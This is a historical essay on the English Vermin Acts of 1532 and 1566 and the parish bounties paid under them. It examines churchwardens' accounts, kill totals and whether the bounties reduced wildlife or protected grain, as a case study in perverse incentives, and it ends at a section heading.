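# The Tudor Vermin Acts and parish bounties as a case of perverse incentives

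## What did the acts of 1532 and 1566 require?

The Tudor Vermin Acts were two English statutes that set cash rewards for killing wild animals that Parliament blamed for eating or spoiling food. Parliament passed the first under Henry VIII, in a session early in 1533, and aimed it at three kinds of bird. The second, passed under Elizabeth I in 1566, covered many more birds and a long list of mammals, including hedgehogs and otters. Parish officers paid the rewards under the second act and recorded the payments in their account books, which Roger Lovegrove used to reconstruct the killing in *Silent Fields* (2007).

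The acts also interest people who study incentives. Parliament wanted to save grain, but nobody can count the grain a dead crow would have eaten, so it set a price on something countable, usually the animal's head. The head is a proxy, a measurable thing that is rewarded in place of the real goal. Rewarding a proxy can create a perverse incentive, one that leads people to act against the reward's purpose. Whether the Tudor bounties did this depends a good deal on who paid, for what, and on what proof, and the two acts differed on those points more than popular accounts suggest.

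### The parish and its money

A parish was a church and the district around it, and in Tudor England it was also the smallest unit of local government. Its churchwardens managed its money and looked after the church building. According to Russell's *The Wonderful World of Churchwardens Accounts*, a guide from the West Sussex Record Office, the minister and parishioners together elected two churchwardens, or four or more in larger places, each year, usually around Easter. Churchwardens also reported misbehaving clergy and parishioners to the bishop, so they had some standing and power among their neighbours.

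The money came mostly from a rate, a local tax on people who held land in the parish. The vestry, a meeting of parishioners, set the rate and approved the churchwardens' spending. At the end of the year the churchwardens declared their account, and if they had spent more than they had collected, the parish repaid them the difference. Richard Budd, churchwarden of West Dean in Sussex in 1771, got back £1 0s 7¼d in this way, though he served two centuries after the acts.

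Budd's refund is in the old currency, in which twelve pence (written d) made a shilling (s) and twenty shillings made a pound. The smallest coin in 1532 was the farthing, a quarter of a penny. Most of the bounties in the acts were a few pence or less.

### The act of 1532

The first act is dated 1532, although Henry VIII gave his assent to it on 7 April 1533. Lawyers treated an act as in force from the first day of the session, which was 4 February, and that day still counted as 1532 because the English year then began on 25 March. Some modern writers date the same statute to 1532 and others to 1533. Its formal citation is 24 Hen. 8 c. 10, the tenth act of the session held in the twenty-fourth year of Henry's reign.

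The 1532 act, titled "An Act made and ordained to destroy Choughs, Crows and Rooks", covered only those three birds, all members of the crow family. "Chough" today means a red-billed bird of sea cliffs, but Tudor writers also used the word for the jackdaw, which is probably the bird most farmers had in mind.

Parliament gave its reasons in a preamble, which Barnard (1911) copied out in *Rooks, Crows, and Choughs*, a letter to the *Spectator*, to correct a writer who seemed to think that the rook's bad name was recent. The preamble said that the birds ate "a wonderful and marvellous great Quantity of Corn and Grain" (corn here means cereals of every kind), both when farmers sowed the seed and when the ears ripened. It said they also wrecked the thatch on houses, barns, ricks and stacks. If people let the birds go on breeding as they had in past years, it warned, much of the grain sown in future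 would be lost, to the ruin of those who grew it. Parliament offered no figures, and because a preamble is meant to justify a law, this one is better evidence of members' fears than of how much the birds ate.

Russell gives another reason for the act, that Henry made it in anticipation of his break with Rome, but nothing in the preamble supports that. The idea may come from the timing, since Parliament stopped English litigants from appealing to the Pope's courts in the same session. But Parliament also renewed a ban on killing calves, banned killing newly weaned cattle, and ordered butchers to sell meat by weight. The crow act fits better with those three measures about food.

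Parliament used three methods to get the birds killed. The first was a duty on everyone to do their best to kill them, on pain of an amercement, a fine that a court set at its discretion. People who did nothing were ordinarily to be reported to the manorial court, a local court that a landlord held for the tenants. Where land had no such court, the report went to the sheriff or to the justices of the peace, the unpaid magistrates who ran each county, according to an old digest of statutes for magistrates that Linguistic DNA reproduces. At least two justices then set the fine according to the size of the offence. Every year, the justices also had to remind people at their sessions to inquire whether their neighbours were obeying.

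In the digest, this fine applies to people who lived on and worked the land in question, while in Barnard's summary the duty applies to "every one". These accounts don't quite conflict, since Parliament could have placed a duty on the whole population and still expected to fine only farmers. But a labourer with no land was less likely to be fined than the act's general wording implies.

Parliament's second method was to require every town and hamlet to provide crow nets and keep them in repair for ten years, at the community's expense. The obligation would have run out in the early 1540s.

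The last was a reward, which anyone who caught the birds could claim at 2d for twelve, 1d for six or a halfpenny for three. The money came from the owner or "farmer" (leaseholding tenant) of the ground where the birds died. If that person refused to pay, the catcher could complain, with proof, to a justice of the peace or to the high constable, the officer in charge of a subdivision of the county. Either could then order the seizure of goods and cattle to raise the money. It seems unlikely that many catchers went to this trouble for twopence.

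The bounty worked out to a sixth of a penny per bird, less than the smallest coin, which is presumably why Parliament set bounties for birds in threes, sixes and dozens. Someone who caught a single rook could not have claimed anything for it.

The reward under the 1532 act was a private debt. It was paid by the person whose crop the birds had been eating, or at least on whose ground they had been caught, and the sum depended on where the birds had died. No parish officer handled the money. A farmer who doubted a catcher's story had a direct reason to question it, because the farmer paid the reward.

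### The act of 1566

Elizabeth's act, 8 Eliz. 1 c. 15, received the royal assent on 2 January 1567, the last day of a session that had opened on 30 September 1566. British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 1* lists it fifteenth of thirty-four acts, under the title "An Act for Preservation of Corn". Parliament renewed it in 1572 as an act "for the preservation of grain", the wording that modern lists of statutes also use.

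Writers on the act usually attribute it to rising food prices, as Russell does. *Henry wasn't just hard on wives*, a short blog post by Philobiblon, attributes both Henry's act and Elizabeth's to a run of bad harvests and rapid population growth, which it says together caused food shortages and disease. Neither source gives prices or harvest years. Still, the 1566 title names the crop instead of the birds named in the 1532 title, which at least fits a Parliament worried about the food supply.

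The largest change under the new act was that churchwardens, rather than the landowner or tenant, paid the rewards. They paid from a fund that each parish had to raise for destroying what Parliament called "noyful fowl and vermin" (noyful meant harmful). Everyone who contributed to the fund now shared the cost of a dead crow, whether or not it had ever been in their fields. The churchwardens were spending the parish's money, and they usually could not tell from the head they were shown where the bird had died.

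Parliament also revived the part of Henry's act that dealt with nets and "shrops", patches of ground strewn with bait to attract the birds. Barnard's summary of the revival mentions this equipment but no new duty to kill. If the summary is complete, the 1566 act offered people money for dead vermin without requiring anyone to kill them. The older duty remained in the statute book, but it applied only to choughs, crows and rooks.

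Magpies joined the three original corvids on the list, and kites and ravens also carried a bounty. Among mammals, Russell names foxes, badgers, polecats, weasels, stoats, wild cats, otters, hedgehogs, rats, mice and moles. Several of these don't obviously eat grain. Foxes and polecats take poultry and otters take fish, so Parliament was evidently protecting food in general, though the act's title was about corn. Weasels and stoats are stranger inclusions, because they hunt the rats and mice that do eat grain and that the same act also put a bounty on.

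The table below compares the known rewards with a farm wage of about 4d a day, the figure given by Philobiblon. The table is partial because the 1566 schedule set rewards for many more creatures.

| Animal | Act | Reward | Number needed to earn 4d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old crow, rook or chough | 1532 | 2d for twelve | 24 |
| Old crow, rook, chough or magpie | 1566 | 1d for three | 12 |
| Young bird of the same kinds | 1566 | 1d for six | 24 |
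| Egg of the same kinds | 1566 | 1d for six | 24 |
| Kite or raven | 1566 | 1d each | 4 |
| Fox or badger | 1566 | 12d each | 1 (worth three days' wages) |

The wage is a rough guide because Philobiblon applies one figure to both reigns. If wages had risen along with prices by 1566, the later rewards were worth somewhat less than the last column implies. Still, a fox earned the same reward as thirty-six old crows, which was a substantial sum for a labourer. Crows were worth hunting only in quantity or alongside other work.

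The bounty for an adult corvid doubled between the two acts, from a sixth of a penny to a third, though some of that increase would have only kept up with the cost of living. The 1566 act paid half the adult rate for a young bird or an egg, which gave a patient collector some reason to leave a nest alone until the birds had grown.

### Which king, which list

Popular accounts often run the two acts together, as a post on Philobiblon does. According to the post, Henry VIII's "Preservation of Grain Act" of 1532 forced every man, woman and child to kill as many creatures as possible from an official list of vermin, and set bounties from a penny for a kite or raven up to 12d for a badger or fox. The post describes Elizabeth as merely strengthening the law in 1566. It also quotes Lovegrove on the irony that many of the listed creatures now have full legal protection.

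Henry's act covered choughs, crows and rooks, as its title shows. The act for preserving corn, or grain, appears in the Lords' list for the session of 1566, and Russell agrees that this act extended the payments to mammals. The fox and badger bounties therefore date from Elizabeth's reign, so the post is mistaken about them. Its lowest price is also wrong, because the bounty was one penny for three old crows.

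Merging the two acts backdates the bounties on foxes, badgers and hedgehogs by more than thirty years. It also hides the change in who paid. Readers would suppose that parishes had paid for heads since the 1530s, but until 1566 it was the occupier of the land who owed the catcher. Finally, it attaches the general duty to kill in Henry's act to the long list of animals in Elizabeth's, which makes the later act sound like a command when it worked mainly by payment.

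### How long the acts lasted

Parliament at first treated the 1566 act as temporary. In 1572 it extended the act, with twelve other statutes, to the end of the next session, and it renewed that extension in 1584, 1586, 1588, 1592 and 1623. Rooks still had low legal standing in 1824, when a landowner sued someone for scaring them out of the trees on his estate. In that case, *Hannam v. Mockett*, which Barnard cites, the court held that the landowner had no claim because rooks were noyful fowl.

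Parliament repealed the 1532 act in July 1856, as one of 120 statutes in an act to repeal laws "which are not in use". Writers disagree about whether the 1566 act was repealed in 1863 or 1869. The earlier date is better supported, because Russell gives it and it matches the Statute Law Revision Act, which received royal assent on 28 July 1863. That act repealed 1,658 old enactments on the ground that they had expired, been superseded or otherwise become unnecessary. In both years Parliament was clearing out old laws, and it did not judge whether the bounties had worked. The repeal dates also don't show when a given parish stopped paying.

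## What do the parish accounts show?

Churchwardens recorded payments for dead animals in the same books as spending on communion wine, bell ropes and roof repairs. For *Silent Fields*, Lovegrove went through the records of 1,579 parishes, about 14% of the total according to a blog review, *Silent fields by Roger Lovegrove* (2009). Most parish records for the period are missing, and he saw little point in searching urban parishes.

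Lovegrove checked 31 of Worcestershire's 218 parishes, also 14%, according to another review, Worcestershire Record's *Silent Fields* (2007). The review explains that he relied mostly on churchwardens' accounts up to the time of the enclosures, when landowners replaced shared open fields with separate private ones. For later years he also used estate records kept by gamekeepers. Landowners paid gamekeepers to kill hawks and stoats to protect their game, so these later records are poor evidence about parish bounties.

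Hitchman and Foster (2015), in *Views from the Parish*, count more than 3,350 parishes in England and Wales with surviving accounts, held in more than 125 record offices. Lovegrove may therefore have seen the accounts of nearly half of these parishes. His sample isn't random, though, because he could only use parishes whose books had survived, and more survive from after 1660 than before.

Brushfield's 1897 study, *On the Destruction of "Vermin" in Rural Parishes*, found few bounty payments recorded before the middle of the seventeenth century, almost a hundred years after the 1566 act. Elizabethan parishes may have largely ignored the act, or they may have paid bounties and later lost the books. The best evidence about the Tudor bounties therefore comes from Stuart and Georgian parishes.

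### Reading the entries

An entry is good evidence that a churchwarden paid somebody for a head, but weaker evidence of how many animals people killed. The surviving books usually hold the final accounts, after the vestry had approved them. According to the University of Bristol's *Churchwardens and their Accounts*, the accounts had no standard format, and from the late seventeenth century parishes more often copied only a summary into the main book. A parish that switched to summaries could appear to have stopped paying for hedgehogs when only its bookkeeping had changed. Hitchman and Foster write that errors in copying and addition are also common.

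Historians sometimes have to estimate the number of animals killed from the payments. At Coughton in Warwickshire, the churchwarden paid 3s 9d in 1729 for one hedgehog and an unstated number of sparrows. Our Warwickshire's *Churchwardens' Account Book, Coughton 1729* takes the rates from later entries, which suggest 2d for a hedgehog and 2d for a dozen sparrows. That leaves 43d for sparrows, or about 258 birds. If the parish was paying 4d a dozen in 1729, the number was half that.

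Some accounts are also missing entirely. The University of Warwick's list of accounts for Edworth in Bedfordshire has none for eight of the forty years from 1760 to 1799. In *Notes from a Peakland Parish*, Porter (1923) transcribed part of the accounts for Hope in Derbyshire, where one of the three churchwardens for 1699 never handed in an account.

These gaps make the totals too low, and so do animals that farmers killed without claiming a bounty. Heads from outside the parish cause a different error, because they credit one parish with another's animals. The accounts wouldn't normally reveal this, but members of a later private club in Kent thought it likely enough to make a rule against it. According to the Kent Archaeological Society's *The West Farleigh & District Sparrow and Rat Club*, birds and rats counted only if members took them in the club's own parishes, and anyone who broke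 the rule owed 5s, the same as the fine for falling 240 sparrows short.

### Malpas, Beckford and Hope

In 1692 the churchwardens of Malpas in Cheshire paid 3s for three foxes, £1 19s 6d for 237 hedgehogs and £1 2s 4d for 268 bullfinches (known locally as "noupes"), a total of £3 4s 10d. Malpas Online's *Naughty Noupes and Rascally Rooks*, the source of these figures, gives the hedgehog rate as a halfpenny a head, but that can't be right, because £1 19s 6d is 474 pence, or exactly 2d per hedgehog.

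The parish paid 1d for each bullfinch. Bullfinches ate the blossom of damson trees and field beans, so they threatened food crops. The case against hedgehogs is less clear, and Malpas Online raises the question of whether people really believed that hedgehogs sucked milk from sleeping cows.

Beckford in Worcestershire has a longer run of figures. Dodge (2005), in *Old Records of 'Vermin' in South Worcestershire*, searched an account book covering 1660 to 1711 and found no payment for a hedgehog until 1695. From then until 1711 the parish paid for 168 of them at 4d each, a total of £2 16s. Between 1703 and 1711 it also paid 2d a dozen for 290½ dozen sparrows, or about £2 8s for nearly 3,500 birds.

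The yearly numbers at Beckford were uneven. Hedgehog payments peaked at 24 in 1705, and sparrow payments peaked in 1707 at 79 dozen, more than a quarter of the nine-year total. The sparrow peak could have come from an unusually large number of sparrows that year or from one person catching an unusual number of them.

Hope, in the Peak District, spent far more. Its accounts for 1686–87 show that the churchwardens paid for ten foxes, five fox cubs, seven badgers, 25 ravens and 205 hedgehogs. These payments came to £7 7s 10d, which was 23% of the £31 19s 9d they spent that year and more than twice the main bill for masonry at the church.

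Two-thirds of the vermin money went on foxes. The ten adults cost 7s 8d each, although the 1566 act set the reward at 1s. The entry is for "Tenn foxes & their heads", so the price was probably the statutory shilling for the head plus a parish bonus of 6s 8d. The cubs cost 4s 4d each, which would be the same shilling plus half the bonus. The next year's payment for three foxes and two cubs matches these prices exactly. In 1691–92 the churchwardens paid a flat 6s 8d a fox "by an agreement within ye parish". Hope also paid 4d for a raven, four times the statutory rate.

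These were large sums locally. Nicholas Low, who worked on the church in 1689–90, earned 8d a day, so a bounty of 7s 8d for a fox was more than eleven days' wages. People in hill country presumably worried more about their lambs than about corn, and set their bounties accordingly.

Records of hedgehog payments survive for several other parishes. The churchwardens at Upton Scudamore in Wiltshire paid 4s 2d for 25 hedgehogs, according to Parish Magazine's *Upton Scudamore ~ Notes From Old Parish Books* (1901). They also paid 12s for 72 dozen sparrows, more than the 10s 4d they spent on bread and wine for the year's four communion services. Cosgrove History's *Cosgrove Churchwardens Accounts 1801* lists two payments in the 1802–03 accounts, each for six hedgehogs.

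| Parish | Period | Hedgehogs | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope, Derbyshire | 1686–87 | 205 | 2d |
| Hope, Derbyshire | 1687–88 | 154 | 2d |
| Malpas, Cheshire | 1692 | 237 | 2d |
| Beckford, Worcestershire | 1695–1711 | 168 | 4d |
| Upton Scudamore, Wiltshire | 1761 or later | 25 | 2d |
| Cosgrove, Northamptonshire | 1802–03 | 12 | 4d |

Catches were not larger where the price was higher. Beckford paid twice as much per hedgehog as Malpas and got about ten a year. But this is weak evidence that price made no difference, because the parishes also differed in size and countryside. Hope's tax assessment of 1661 has separate entries for eighteen hamlets or groups of hamlets, so its churchwardens were buying hedgehogs from a wide area.

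### The largest totals

Wirksworth, also in the Peak District, paid for 1,775 raven heads over 18 years of the seventeenth century, nearly a hundred a year. The zoologist Tim Birkhead picked out this figure in *Bounties paid in barren lands* (2007), his review of Lovegrove's book for Times Higher Education. Hope paid for 25 ravens in one year and 19 in the next, so Wirksworth's total is high for the district but not implausible.

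The sparrow totals are much larger. Cragoe and McDonagh (2013), in *Parliamentary enclosure, vermin and the cultural life of English parishes, 1750–1850*, cite a calculation by J. Palmer that people killed 6.5 million sparrows in a sample of 79 Bedfordshire parishes between 1685 and 1873. That is about 440 sparrows per parish per year, which is believable given that Beckford averaged 387 a year from 1703 to 1711.

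Lovegrove estimated that people deliberately killed at least 100 million house sparrows between 1700 and 1930. That period includes decades in which few parishes were still paying bounties. By then sparrow clubs did some of the killing, such as the one Russell mentions at Ashurst in Sussex, which dated from 1860.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Palmer's. If 1,579 parishes were 14% of the total, there were about 11,300 parishes, and at the Bedfordshire rate they would have killed more than 900 million sparrows. Either the true total was far above Lovegrove's minimum, or Bedfordshire killed far more sparrows than most places. Ashton under Hill, next to Beckford, provides some support for the second explanation, since it paid for only about 135 sparrows a year between 1805 and 1844. One county's rate is not a reliable basis for a national figure.

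### Local custom

Parishes also differed in which animals they paid for, and some of these differences can be explained. Lovegrove found that most payments for moles came from the open-field districts of the East Midlands. Within Northamptonshire, Cragoe and McDonagh found mole payments in only two western parishes but six eastern ones. Some people protected moles because they believed the animals loosened the soil. Green woodpeckers were also listed as vermin, and Worcestershire Record notes that they drilled holes in wooden-shingled church steeples. Churchwardens had to maintain the steeples, so they had a reason to want woodpeckers killed apart from Parliament's concern about grain.

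Much of the variation has no obvious cause, however, and the review *Silent fields by Roger Lovegrove* attributes it to local idiosyncrasy. In Hope, for example, a churchwarden named John Sykes paid 1s for killing vermin in 1748–49. The parish let it pass as a mistake made "thro' ignorance" but said that it would not allow such payments in future. Sykes was arguably right in law, since the 1566 act was still on the statute book. Ten years later the churchwardens were paying for foxes again, including 3s 4d for "half a fox". Another parish may have paid for the other half, or the animal may have been a cub, since the price for a cub was the same.

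In practice, a parish could raise the statutory price, drop an animal from the list or refuse to pay at all. People in different parishes therefore faced quite different incentives, although all were nominally under the same act.

### Who brought in the heads

Northamptonshire has the best evidence about the catchers. McDonagh and Daniels (2012), in *Enclosure stories*, found that bounty payments there continued through the eighteenth-century enclosures and trailed off only in the 1820s and 1830s. This was true even at Staverton and Yelvertoft, where acts of Parliament had enclosed more than 90% of the land. Enclosure might have been expected to end the bounties, which churchwardens paid out of a parish rate, because on enclosed land a dead sparrow benefited the owner of one field instead of everyone who farmed in common.

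Catchers could carry on partly because the common law did not treat entering private land in pursuit of vermin as trespass. McDonagh and Daniels compared the accounts with other local records and identified claimants of every rank and age, including substantial farmers, labourers, cottagers' children, elderly paupers and gamekeepers. Most brought in only a few animals a year.

Cragoe and McDonagh conclude that villagers caught vermin together for recreation as well as for money. The game laws kept most people from taking hares and pheasants, but ordinary villagers could still hunt vermin. Hardly anyone caught enough to live on the bounties, which is consistent with recreation but also with children earning a few pence, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the accounts. If recreation mattered, though, the parish paid for some animals that people would have killed without a bounty.

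At Blakesley, few of the people who brought in sparrows and hedgehogs in the 1760s and 1770 seem to have paid the church rate, so the money went mostly from landholders to people without land. Pitstone Museum, in its history of the Buckinghamshire parish, argues that the bounties there had become a concealed form of poor relief. The churchwardens spent 1s 2d on sparrows in 1800, and the whole vermin bill was 9s 6d in 1808 and 17s 4d in 1816, a period when poverty was also growing. Payments ended in 1836–37, soon after a new poor law had moved most of the responsibility for relief from the parish to a larger union.

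The timing is suggestive, except in 1828, when Thomas Woodman became churchwarden and suspended the payments, apparently to get the accounts out of debt, although the need for relief was still rising. When payments resumed four years later, for sparrows only, they came to £5 10s, about a fifth of the year's combined spending from the church rate and charity rents. At Pitstone's usual 4d a dozen, that would have paid for nearly 4,000 sparrows.

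### How the payments ended

Other parishes narrowed their lists in the same way. In 1826 the vestry at Malpas resolved to pay only for sparrows, at 3d a dozen. But by 1830 the parish had agreed to pay for rooks again and had doubled the rate for old sparrows to 6d.

In 1843 the vestry at Yapton in Sussex revived something like the duty to kill in Henry VIII's act. According to its minutes, which Russell describes, everyone who occupied land had to kill one sparrow per acre by a set date, or pay 1s for each dozen they fell short. A farmer with 120 acres owed ten dozen sparrows or 10s. If sparrows cost about as much in Sussex as they had at Malpas, buying the birds from local boys would have been cheaper than paying the fine.

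Ashton under Hill made its last payment in 1844. In the 1850s, a parliamentary report on church rates noted that some parishes might still be spending money on sparrows, moles and foxes, but that such payments were "being discontinued".

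## Did the bounties work?

The bounties could have succeeded in making the listed animals scarcer or in saving grain, which was what Parliament wanted. A parish could have achieved either one without the other. Killing sparrows around a ripening wheat field might save some of the wheat even if there were just as many sparrows the next summer, while killing every kite in the county would save none, because kites don't eat wheat.

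### Lovegrove and Birkhead

The *Observer* blamed the Tudor law for bringing many native species close to extinction, in a story that survives in extract as History News Network's *Tudors drove wildlife to the brink*. Lovegrove, a former director of the conservation charity the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), told the newspaper that "the impact has been catastrophic." His claim was probably broader than the newspaper's, since he had studied the deliberate killing of wildlife from the Middle Ages onwards.

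McCarthy (2010), in *The tragic loss of British wildlife*, divides the killing that Lovegrove described into two phases. Country people killed for bounties from about 1530 to 1800, and gamekeepers then killed predators on shooting estates until 1914. The first phase was probably shorter in practice, given how few records of payments survive from before the mid-seventeenth century. McCarthy blames the two phases together for driving polecats, pine martens, wildcats, hen harriers and red kites into remote parts of the country, without saying how much the bounties contributed.

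Birkhead admired the book, but in his review for Times Higher Education he wrote that bounty-hunting "did not work". He made an exception for the coypu, a large South American rodent introduced to Britain. Otherwise, he argued, numbers "bounced back" once the persecution stopped. He explained this partly by hunters' interest in keeping their quarry alive, and added that bounties paid best when the animals were most abundant.

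The prices in the 1566 act show how this second effect would work. At 1d for three old crows, someone who caught twelve in a day earned 4d, about the same as a farm labourer. If crows became half as common and the catcher got only six, he would earn 2d, and farm work would pay better. He would tend to give up while plenty of crows were left to breed. To wipe out its crows, a parish would have had to raise the bounty as they became scarcer.

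This argument is weaker for animals with high bounties. The bounty for a fox was three days' wages under the act and more than eleven at Hope, so even a long search could be worth a catcher's time. The argument is also weaker for people who weren't comparing the bounty with a wage, such as children, or the villagers who Cragoe and McDonagh think hunted vermin partly for fun.

### Sparrows, ravens and kites

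Sparrows fit Birkhead's view best, even on Lovegrove's own figures. Lovegrove thought people had killed at least 100 million sparrows, but Holmes (2016) points out in *The Sparrow Question* that Lovegrove also thought the British population stayed largely stable until the late twentieth century. Sparrows can raise several broods in a summer, so the survivors soon make up the losses. Their numbers eventually fell, but long after parishes had stopped paying bounties, and Birkhead blames modern farming.

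Ravens and kites usually raise one brood a year and don't start breeding until they are two or three years old, so the same rate of killing harms them more than faster-breeding birds. Birkhead writes that shepherds and gamekeepers had persecuted the raven since the 1500s and that by the late nineteenth century it survived only on Britain's western margins, which is hard to reconcile with his general claim.

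It isn't clear that bounties wiped out the Peak District's ravens. The last breeding ravens there died in the 1860s, at least 160 years after Wirksworth had paid for nearly a hundred heads a year. A pair or two returned in the 1990s, but a few years later someone apparently wiped them out again by lacing a dead sheep with poison.

The red kite fits Birkhead's argument less well, because it had hardly recovered decades after the last parish bounties. The RSPB says it died out in England in 1871 and in Scotland in 1879, and elsewhere that only about five breeding pairs were left by the early 1900s. A 1968–72 survey cited by the Game and Wildlife Conservation Trust (GWCT) found 19 pairs, all in central Wales.

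Kite numbers rose quickly only after conservationists released birds in England and Scotland. BirdLife International's *Red List update* (2021) puts the British population at nearly 6,000 pairs. The British Trust for Ornithology finds little good evidence about what drove the increase, but suggests the released birds may have benefited from empty habitat and a lack of competition from other kites.

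Birkhead could reply that people had never quite stopped persecuting kites. That would rescue his claim but make it hard to test, since any species that failed to recover could count as one that people were still killing. The reply doesn't help with the goshawk and the sea eagle, which according to *Silent fields by Roger Lovegrove* disappeared completely. A population that has died out can't recover unless birds arrive from elsewhere.

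Foxes remained widespread, as Birkhead would predict, but Lovegrove concluded that there were fewer in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries than today. Jones (2009) argues in *The Environmental Effects of Blood Sports in Lowland England since 1750* that ritualised foxhunting replaced more effective control and encouraged pests. If parish bounties were part of that earlier control, they may have held fox numbers down without coming close to eliminating them.

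Birkhead is probably right about sparrows but too sweeping about slow breeders. Lovegrove fairly calls the fate of kites "catastrophic", but they survived in England for three centuries after the 1566 act and faced other threats by the time they disappeared.

### Other causes of decline

Gamekeepers were the most important of these. Birkhead puts their number in Britain at 23,000 in the early 1900s, about twice the number of parishes in England and Wales. A keeper's job was to protect game, so he presumably had a reason to go on trapping polecats after they became too rare to be worth a bounty-hunter's time.

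*Recent history, current status, conservation and management of native mammalian carnivore species* (Sainsbury, Shore and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on Britain's eight native carnivores. It cites a 1977 study by Langley and Yalden that attributed the decline of the wildcat, pine marten and polecat in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries largely to gamekeepers. All three survived only where keepers were least active. Keepers also reduced badger numbers, in East Anglia to a tenth of those in neighbouring counties. But by the twentieth century, foxes, stoats and weasels seemed unaffected. Foxes probably had some protection because people wanted to hunt them.

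The best evidence that gamekeepers were suppressing these animals comes from the First World War. Landowners stopped shooting for sport, a generation of keepers was lost, and reports from the time suggest that the worst-hit species began to recover almost immediately. Parish bounties had ended more than half a century earlier in most places, so they can't have been what was still keeping numbers low. They could have reduced the populations before the keepers arrived, but the wartime recovery isn't evidence either way.

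The University of Exeter's *Wild carnivores stage a comeback in Britain*, a summary of the same review, adds that carnivores have largely recovered by themselves since the 1960s wherever people stopped or reduced the harm. This supports Birkhead's idea of a rebound, at least for mammals. The wildcat is the exception, partly because it interbreeds with domestic cats.

Farming unintentionally changed the numbers of some animals. Williamson (2018), in *How Natural is Natural*, gives the example of the wood pigeon, which Parliament left off the Elizabethan list because it was still rare and lived mostly in woods. From the later seventeenth century farmers grew turnips and clover, which gave pigeons winter food in the fields, and their numbers rose steadily. In 1780 the naturalist Gilbert White attributed the bird's success to "the vast increase in turnips". Enclosure and new crops could likewise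 have raised or lowered the numbers of listed species, regardless of the bounties.

A fall in a species' numbers does not by itself show that the bounties worked. Otter numbers fell slowly from the late eighteenth century, when people hunted them for sport and killed them to protect fish. The steepest fall came in the late 1950s, and Sainsbury and colleagues report that the probable cause was dieldrin, a pesticide that farmers used on seed and sheep. The Vermin Acts therefore do not explain the drop in otter numbers between 1566 and 1970.

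There was also a market for fur. In *Changes in the status and distribution of mammals of the order Carnivora*, Howes (2009) traced the history of Yorkshire's carnivores over four centuries, largely from churchwardens' accounts. Howes notes that people killed foxes, otters, stoats, pine martens, wildcats and even polecats for their pelts. A trapper might therefore have taken the same animal with or without a bounty. Egg collectors and taxidermists also created demand for kites, which probably grew as the birds became rare, because rarity raised the value of a specimen but not the fixed bounty.

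### Why payments can't separate the causes

The number of heads a parish paid for depended on how many animals there were, but also on how many people hunted them, how hard they tried, and whether the churchwardens would pay. Ten years without a polecat in the accounts might mean that the polecats had gone, but it might equally mean that the one man who trapped them had died, or that a new gamekeeper was killing them without claiming the bounty.

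Churchwardens had no reason to record how long someone spent catching a dozen sparrows, so their accounts lack the measure of effort that foxhunting records provide. Howes calculated kills per hundred days' hunting for eleven Yorkshire hunts, and for eight of them he also worked out how far the hunt had to search before it found a fox. Both measures relate foxes to hunting effort, so they give some idea of how common foxes were.

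Howes also transcribed 10,582 bounty payments from Yorkshire parishes and compared trends in the animals with the timing and extent of enclosure. His earlier work on otters and polecats had convinced him that bounty records could support or challenge the dates that naturalists gave for a decline. An accurate date can rule out a cause, since Victorian gamekeepers can't have caused the decline of an animal that was already rare in 1700. Dates are less help in choosing between causes that overlapped for decades, as bounties, enclosure and gamekeeping did.

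According to Worcestershire Record, Lovegrove argued that people too often blame Victorian and Edwardian keepers for a campaign that began centuries earlier. The killing did begin earlier, but his figures can't show which phase did more damage. He switches to keepers' records for the years after enclosure, at about the same time as the suspected cause changes from parish bounties to keepers.

Jones also doubts the parish totals. St Mary Bourne in Hampshire paid for foxes killed in five other parishes, so it is risky to treat each parish's account separately, as Lovegrove did. A Victorian history of St Mary Bourne gives far higher totals than Lovegrove's.

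Records unrelated to bounties offer one way round these problems. *The Atlas of Early Modern Wildlife* (Raye, 2025) collects more than 11,000 records of where writers reported particular species, from over 400 texts written between 1519 and 1772. These could help show whether kites or polecats had disappeared from a district before keepers became numerous. But they give places instead of numbers, so a species could become much rarer without the records changing.

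### Did the killing save grain?

People had understandable reasons to think the bounties worked. In a review of Williamson's book on the history of English wildlife, O'Connor (2014) reports Williamson's argument that much of the killing was done by people who had good reason to fear for their small crops, even if they were mistaken about some of the animals. Williamson used the same kinds of evidence as Lovegrove but considered the whole landscape instead of one species at a time. O'Connor finds his account subtler than Lovegrove's, and adds that nobody should blame villagers for making a few pence from the parish. This persuasively explains why people killed vermin, but it doesn't show that the killing protected their crops.

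Victorians argued for fifty years about whether killing sparrows worked. Some farmers at a meeting in Chester in 1889 thought that sparrows destroyed a tenth of their crops. One had spent £1 17s 9d of his own money on killing 1,835 birds, about 3d a dozen. On the other side, a writer in the *Glasgow Herald* in 1868 counted beetle wing cases under a nest and estimated that one pair of sparrows could feed their young 14,000 cockchafers. Holmes also describes a fruit grower who poisoned his sparrows and then lost the leaves of whole bushes to caterpillars.

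Naturalists dissected sparrows to find out whether the birds did more harm than good. Russell examined thousands of stomachs and concluded in 1883 that corn made up 95% of the diet. Gurney dissected nearly 800 sparrows and estimated the share at about 75% for adults. He thought sparrows ordinarily did more harm than good, but he warned against exterminating them in case some insect or weed became unusually abundant.

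These figures make it plausible that killing a sparrow saved some grain. They don't show how much, because the wheat in a sparrow's stomach could have come from a standing crop or from grain spilt in a farmyard, and another sparrow might soon have replaced the dead one.

The bounties may even have increased grain losses to mammals. Howes thinks it highly likely that the 1566 act helped grain-eating mammals by getting their predators killed. His reasoning is sound, but he doesn't measure the effect, which depends on the bounties having reduced the number of predators. If control affected stoats and weasels as little as Sainsbury and colleagues suggest, rats and mice gained less from the act than Howes supposes.

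To find out whether the acts saved grain, a historian would need harvest figures from parishes that paid bounties and parishes that didn't, on similar soil and in the same years. Even then, the comparison could be misleading, because parishes with the most sparrows were presumably the most likely to pay, and their harvests might have been worse despite the bounties. Birds also cross parish boundaries, so a parish that paid nothing could have benefited from its neighbour's spending.

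A better test would compare harvests before and after a parish changed its policy for an unrelated reason. One possible candidate is Pitstone, which suspended payments in 1828, apparently more because of debt than because of sparrows. None of the sources consulted makes either comparison, so they cannot show whether the bounties saved any grain.

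## What kind of incentive failure was it?

If the bounties saved little grain, Parliament may have listed the wrong animals or paid for something too loosely connected with the harvest. Catchers may also have had a reason to keep vermin alive, or churchwardens may have paid for animals that nobody had killed. These failures need different remedies, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

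### Four terms

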